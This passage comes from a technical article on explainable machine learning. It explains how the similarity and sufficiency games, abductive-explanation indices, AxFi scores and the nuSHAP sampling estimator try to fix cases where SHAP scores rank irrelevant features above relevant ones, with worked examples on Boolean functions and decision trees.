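|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 − 6α, 1 + 2α, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| feature 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 1 + 2α, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the similarity game, feature 1 adds 1/2 whether it comes first or second, so it scores 1/2. Feature 2 never adds anything and scores 0. In the sufficiency game, feature 1 adds 1 in either order, so it scores 1, and feature 2 again scores 0. The number α, which was feature 2's ordinary SHAP score, no longer affects the scores.

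With the similarity game, a feature that guarantees the prediction by itself has a positive score in every model, not only the one in this table. The game's worths are always averages of 0s and 1s, as they are for a Boolean function with output 1, so the earlier argument about such functions applies.

The game is also easy to implement. The paper's prototype, sSHAP, runs the SHAP tool on the yes-or-no question instead of the original model, which hardly affects the running time. The paper compared sSHAP with SHAP on six small decision trees from the critics' earlier work. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 instances, while sSHAP never did. But these trees were counterexamples that depended on having more than two output values, so the test covers only the kind of failure the similarity game was designed to remove.

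### Why the failures of Boolean functions remain

If a model outputs only 0 and 1, replacing the SHAP game with the similarity game changes at most the signs of the scores. When the instance's output is 1, the answer to the yes-or-no question is yes exactly when the model outputs 1, so the two games are identical. When the instance's output is 0, the answer is yes exactly when the model outputs 0. Each set of features is then worth 1 minus its worth in the SHAP game, so every contribution, and therefore every score, changes sign.

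Reversing all the signs doesn't change a ranking by absolute score. Zeros also stay zero, and scores that shared a sign still share one. All the counts for Boolean functions of four features are therefore the same in the similarity game. An irrelevant feature still outranks a relevant one in 62% of functions and one instance in ten. In the four-feature switch example, the switch now scores −11/64 and the three relevant features score 23/192 each, so the irrelevant switch still ranks first.

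An irrelevant feature can even outrank a feature that guarantees the prediction alone, if features are ranked by the absolute value of their scores. In an example that is not from the paper, a lock has three dials with ten positions each. The model outputs 0 if dial 3 is at 7 and neither dial 1 nor dial 2 is, and 1 otherwise. In the instance being explained, all three dials are at 7, so the output is 1. Dial 1 alone guarantees this output, and so does dial 2, which makes dial 3 irrelevant. If all positions are equally likely, the similarity game gives dials 1 and 2 a score of 0.162 each and dial 3 a score of −0.243. The sufficiency game gives dials 1 and 2 a score of 1/2 each and dial 3 a score of 0.

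This separates two faults that appeared together in the college tree. The similarity game removes the first, which is the dependence on class numbers. The second comes from measuring changes in an average. Fixing an irrelevant feature can change the probability of the instance's output, just as it can change an expected output. Removing this second fault requires a game that ignores all changes in probability short of certainty.

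The new definition avoids all the known unsatisfactory cases with the sufficiency game but not with the similarity game, although the abstract of *Towards trustable SHAP scores* makes the claim without this distinction. The paper states that the similarity game has the problems found for Boolean classifiers, but later reports that some of them were not observed in its experiments and leaves open whether those can occur. The reversal of signs already shows that every issue the critics counted in Boolean functions can occur with the similarity game. In his July 2026 talk, Marques-Silva called the similarity game "an initial compromise" and said that the issues with Boolean classifiers remain.

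### Scoring features by the guarantees they complete

Suppose we fix the features to the instance's values one at a time, in random order. At first the prediction can still change, but at some point it no longer can. In the sufficiency game, a feature's score is the probability that fixing it is the step that rules out any further change. The scores are never negative and always add up to 1. This is Shapley and Shubik's measure of voting power, applied to features.

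Contributions can't cancel in this game, because fixing more features never breaks a guarantee. Each contribution is 0 or 1. The second required property follows in two steps:

1. Suppose a feature completes a guarantee. Then the set including it contains an abductive explanation, and that explanation must include the feature, because the other features were not enough. So the feature is relevant.
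2. Suppose a feature is relevant. Then it belongs to an abductive explanation, and it completes the guarantee whenever it arrives just after the rest of that explanation. So its score is above zero.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* also proves that the scores stay the same if the game is based on contrastive explanations. In that game, a set is worth 1 if changing its features can change the prediction. The scores are equal because the feature that completes a set guaranteeing the prediction in one order of arrival is the feature that first makes a change possible in the reverse order, and both orders are equally likely.

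The repair also partly answers the complaint that relevance is all-or-nothing. In the earlier model with 20 relevant features and one exception, feature 1 completes the guarantee unless it arrives first, so its corrected score is 19/20, and each of the others scores about 0.0026. That ranking is reasonable, but the other 19 features together receive 5% of the credit for ruling out one input in about half a million, and they would receive the same 5% if that input were common. Scores from the sufficiency game don't depend on how likely each input is, as long as it is possible. This avoids the need to choose a distribution, but it also means the scores don't reflect how often a feature matters.

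The scores also do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. In the earlier committee vote of three to two, each vote in favour scores 1/3 and each vote against scores 0. The five members' scores would be the same if those three had voted against the proposal and the other two for it.

For regression models, the corrected scores also depend on the tolerance δ. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* uses the two-feature table with α = 1/4, so the outputs are −1/2, 3/2, 1 and 1, and it sets δ to 0.5. But 3/2 is within 0.5 of the instance's output of 1, so fixing feature 2 alone guarantees a similar output. Both features become relevant, and each scores 1/8 in the similarity game and 1/2 in the sufficiency game. The paper's analysis treats 3/2 as a different output, which requires a smaller tolerance. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues avoid this problem by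 counting outputs as the same only if they are equal.

The slip matters because value independence fails for a fixed tolerance above zero. If α rises from 1/4 to 1/2 while δ stays at 0.5, the output 3/2 becomes 2 and no longer counts as similar, so the sufficiency scores change from 1/2 each to 1 and 0. The critics' complaint that SHAP depends on output values therefore also applies to their fix, but only when an output crosses the tolerance.

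### Scores that weight explanations directly

Other scores use the list of abductive explanations instead of the random order. Formal feature attribution is the share of these explanations that contain a feature. Its weighted version gives more credit to features in short explanations.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) derives three such scores from lists of axioms. Two come from the study of voting. The Holler–Packel index counts the explanations that contain a feature, much like formal feature attribution, and the Deegan–Packel index divides the credit for each explanation among its features, like the weighted version. The third, the responsibility index, is 1 divided by the number of features in the shortest explanation that contains the feature. None of these is a Shapley value of the sufficiency game, because they use only the minimal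 sets that guarantee the prediction, while the Shapley value also depends on every larger set.

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) propose a different game in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*. They object that the sufficiency game gives every set without a guarantee a worth of 0, even if one set comes much closer to a guarantee than another. They measure closeness using adversarial examples, which here are inputs altered only as much as necessary to change the prediction. Each example belongs to exactly one contrastive explanation, the set of features that it alters. Fixing any one of those features to the instance's value rules the example out.

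In their game, a set earns credit for each contrastive explanation with which it shares a feature. The credit is w, the number of adversarial examples that belong to that explanation, divided by the total number of contrastive explanations. This gives simple formulas for their scores, which they call AxFi. If a contrastive explanation has k features, each is equally likely to be added first, so the Shapley version gives each feature 1/k of the credit. The Banzhaf version gives each feature 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ of the credit, because that is the fraction of sets that contain none of the other k − 1 features. A feature's score is the sum of its shares over all the contrastive explanations that contain it.

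In their example, features 1 and 3 have three possible values and feature 2 has two. The contrastive explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, with one, four and two adversarial examples, respectively. Feature 1 scores (1/3) × (1/2 + 4/2) = 5/6, feature 2 scores 1/2 and feature 3 scores 1. In the sufficiency game, any two features guarantee the prediction, so all three score 1/3. AxFi scores them differently because changing features 1 and 3 together can alter the prediction in more ways than changing either other pair. A drawback is that the number of ways also depends on how finely the data divide each feature's values. Splitting one category into two that the model treats alike can raise a count. The software by Huang and colleagues instead uses the proportion of altered inputs that change the prediction, which reduces this effect.

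The function f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND (x₃ OR x₄)) at (1, 1, 1, 1), where formal feature attribution and the corrected SHAP score already differed, allows a wider comparison. Its abductive explanations are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, and its contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. With binary features, each contrastive explanation corresponds to exactly one adversarial example.

| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Features 3 and 4, each |
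|---|---|---|---|
| Formal feature attribution | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted formal feature attribution | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Responsibility index | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of the sufficiency game | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| AxFi, Shapley version | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| AxFi, Banzhaf version | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

All six scores would be zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones, but they differ on whether feature 1 ranks first and whether feature 2 outranks features 3 and 4. Huang and colleagues also found differences in ranking on data about repeat offending. The two AxFi versions usually had very similar top features, but these often differed from the top features under weighted formal feature attribution. Replacing the SHAP game therefore removes the conflict with relevance but does not produce a unique correct ranking.

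A decision tree can have exponentially many abductive explanations, but an algorithm can list all its contrastive explanations in polynomial time. Huang and colleagues use this to compute exact AxFi scores, also in polynomial time. On a tree trained on the adult income data, AxFi took about a third as long as weighted formal feature attribution. For boosted trees, finding the explanations is hard, and AxFi also has to estimate the number of adversarial examples from 5,000 samples per explanation. On one vehicle dataset, it took hundreds of thousands of times as long as the SHAP tool.

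### How nuSHAP estimates corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues report that nobody has yet devised a polynomial-time algorithm for exact scores in the sufficiency game. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* points out one exception, a model given as a complete table of inputs and outputs, but such tables are practical only for a few features. The sufficiency game removes more of the failures than the similarity game, but its scores are harder to compute. For circuits that allow exact SHAP scores in polynomial time, exact similarity scores also take polynomial time, whereas exact sufficiency scores are NP-hard.

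nuSHAP, the critics' tool, therefore estimates the scores. It uses an algorithm from *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* by Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), which works as follows for the sufficiency game:

1. Choose a margin of error and the probability of staying within it, and work out how many random orders this requires.
2. Draw a random order of the features, and fix them one at a time to the instance's values.
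3. After each step, check whether the fixed features guarantee the prediction. Give one point to the feature that completes the guarantee.
4. Repeat for all the orders, then divide each feature's points by the number of orders.

Marques-Silva and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree that has four yes-or-no features. In the instance being explained, all four are 1, and the only abductive explanation is {1, 2}. If the features are added in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the prediction is guaranteed only once feature 2 is added, so feature 2 gets the point. Across all orders, features 1 and 2 are each added after the other half the time, so each has an exact score of 1/2, and features 3 and 4 score 0. The ordinary SHAP scores are 0 for features 1 and 2, −0.042 for feature 3 and −0.208 for feature 4.

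An irrelevant feature never completes a guarantee, so even a rough estimate gives it exactly zero. A relevant feature can also get an estimate of zero if the orders in which it completes a guarantee are rare and the algorithm samples none of them, so an estimated zero is weaker evidence of irrelevance than an exact one.

Precise estimates take a lot of computation. The nuSHAP experiments use a margin of 0.0015 and a probability of 98.5%, which requires about 660,000 random orders if the errors are normally distributed and the variance is as large as possible. The guarantee covers each feature separately, so with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, about 12 scores on average could still fall outside the margin.

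### What checking a sample can miss

Each random order requires repeated checks of whether a set guarantees the prediction, so the checks must be fast. For decision trees and several other types of model, an exact check takes polynomial time. The resulting estimates apply to the whole model, and their only uncertainty is the error margin. For complex models, an automated reasoner would have to solve a hard problem at every exact check, so nuSHAP uses the sample-based check from its experiments, which can also use the training data.

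The check uses only the sampled inputs whose prediction differs from the instance's. Fixing a feature rules out every such input that has a different value for that feature. If a set of fixed features rules out all of these inputs, it counts as guaranteeing the prediction.

In the four-feature tree, suppose the sample contains all 16 inputs and the set to check is {1, 3, 4}. Twelve inputs have a different prediction. Fixing feature 1 at 1 rules out eight of them, fixing feature 3 rules out two more, and fixing feature 4 rules out one. The input (1, 0, 1, 1) remains, so {1, 3, 4} does not guarantee the prediction. A check takes time proportional to the number of features times the number of inputs. Listing the sample's contrastive explanations first can make the check faster, because the set then only needs to share a feature with each of them.

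Marques-Silva and colleagues describe explanations computed from a sample as "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". The check can wrongly pass a set but never wrongly reject one, while the scores can be too high or too low.

In the two-feature table, an irrelevant feature can gain credit if the sample is missing one input. Suppose the sample contains every input except (0, 1). The only remaining input with a different output is (0, 0), and fixing feature 2 at 1 rules it out. So {2} now passes the check, as {1} does, and each feature scores 1/2. With all four inputs, feature 1 scored 1 and feature 2, the irrelevant one, scored 0. Drawing more random orders would not correct this error, because the missing input causes it.

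A relevant feature can score 0 in the same way. For x₁ AND x₂ at (1, 1), both features are relevant and score 1/2 each. If the sample lacks (0, 1), fixing feature 2 rules out both remaining inputs with output 0, so feature 2 scores 1 and feature 1 scores 0. The two requirements, that every irrelevant feature scores zero and every relevant one does not, therefore hold only relative to the sample. The same limit applies to nuSHAP's measured disagreement with the SHAP tool.
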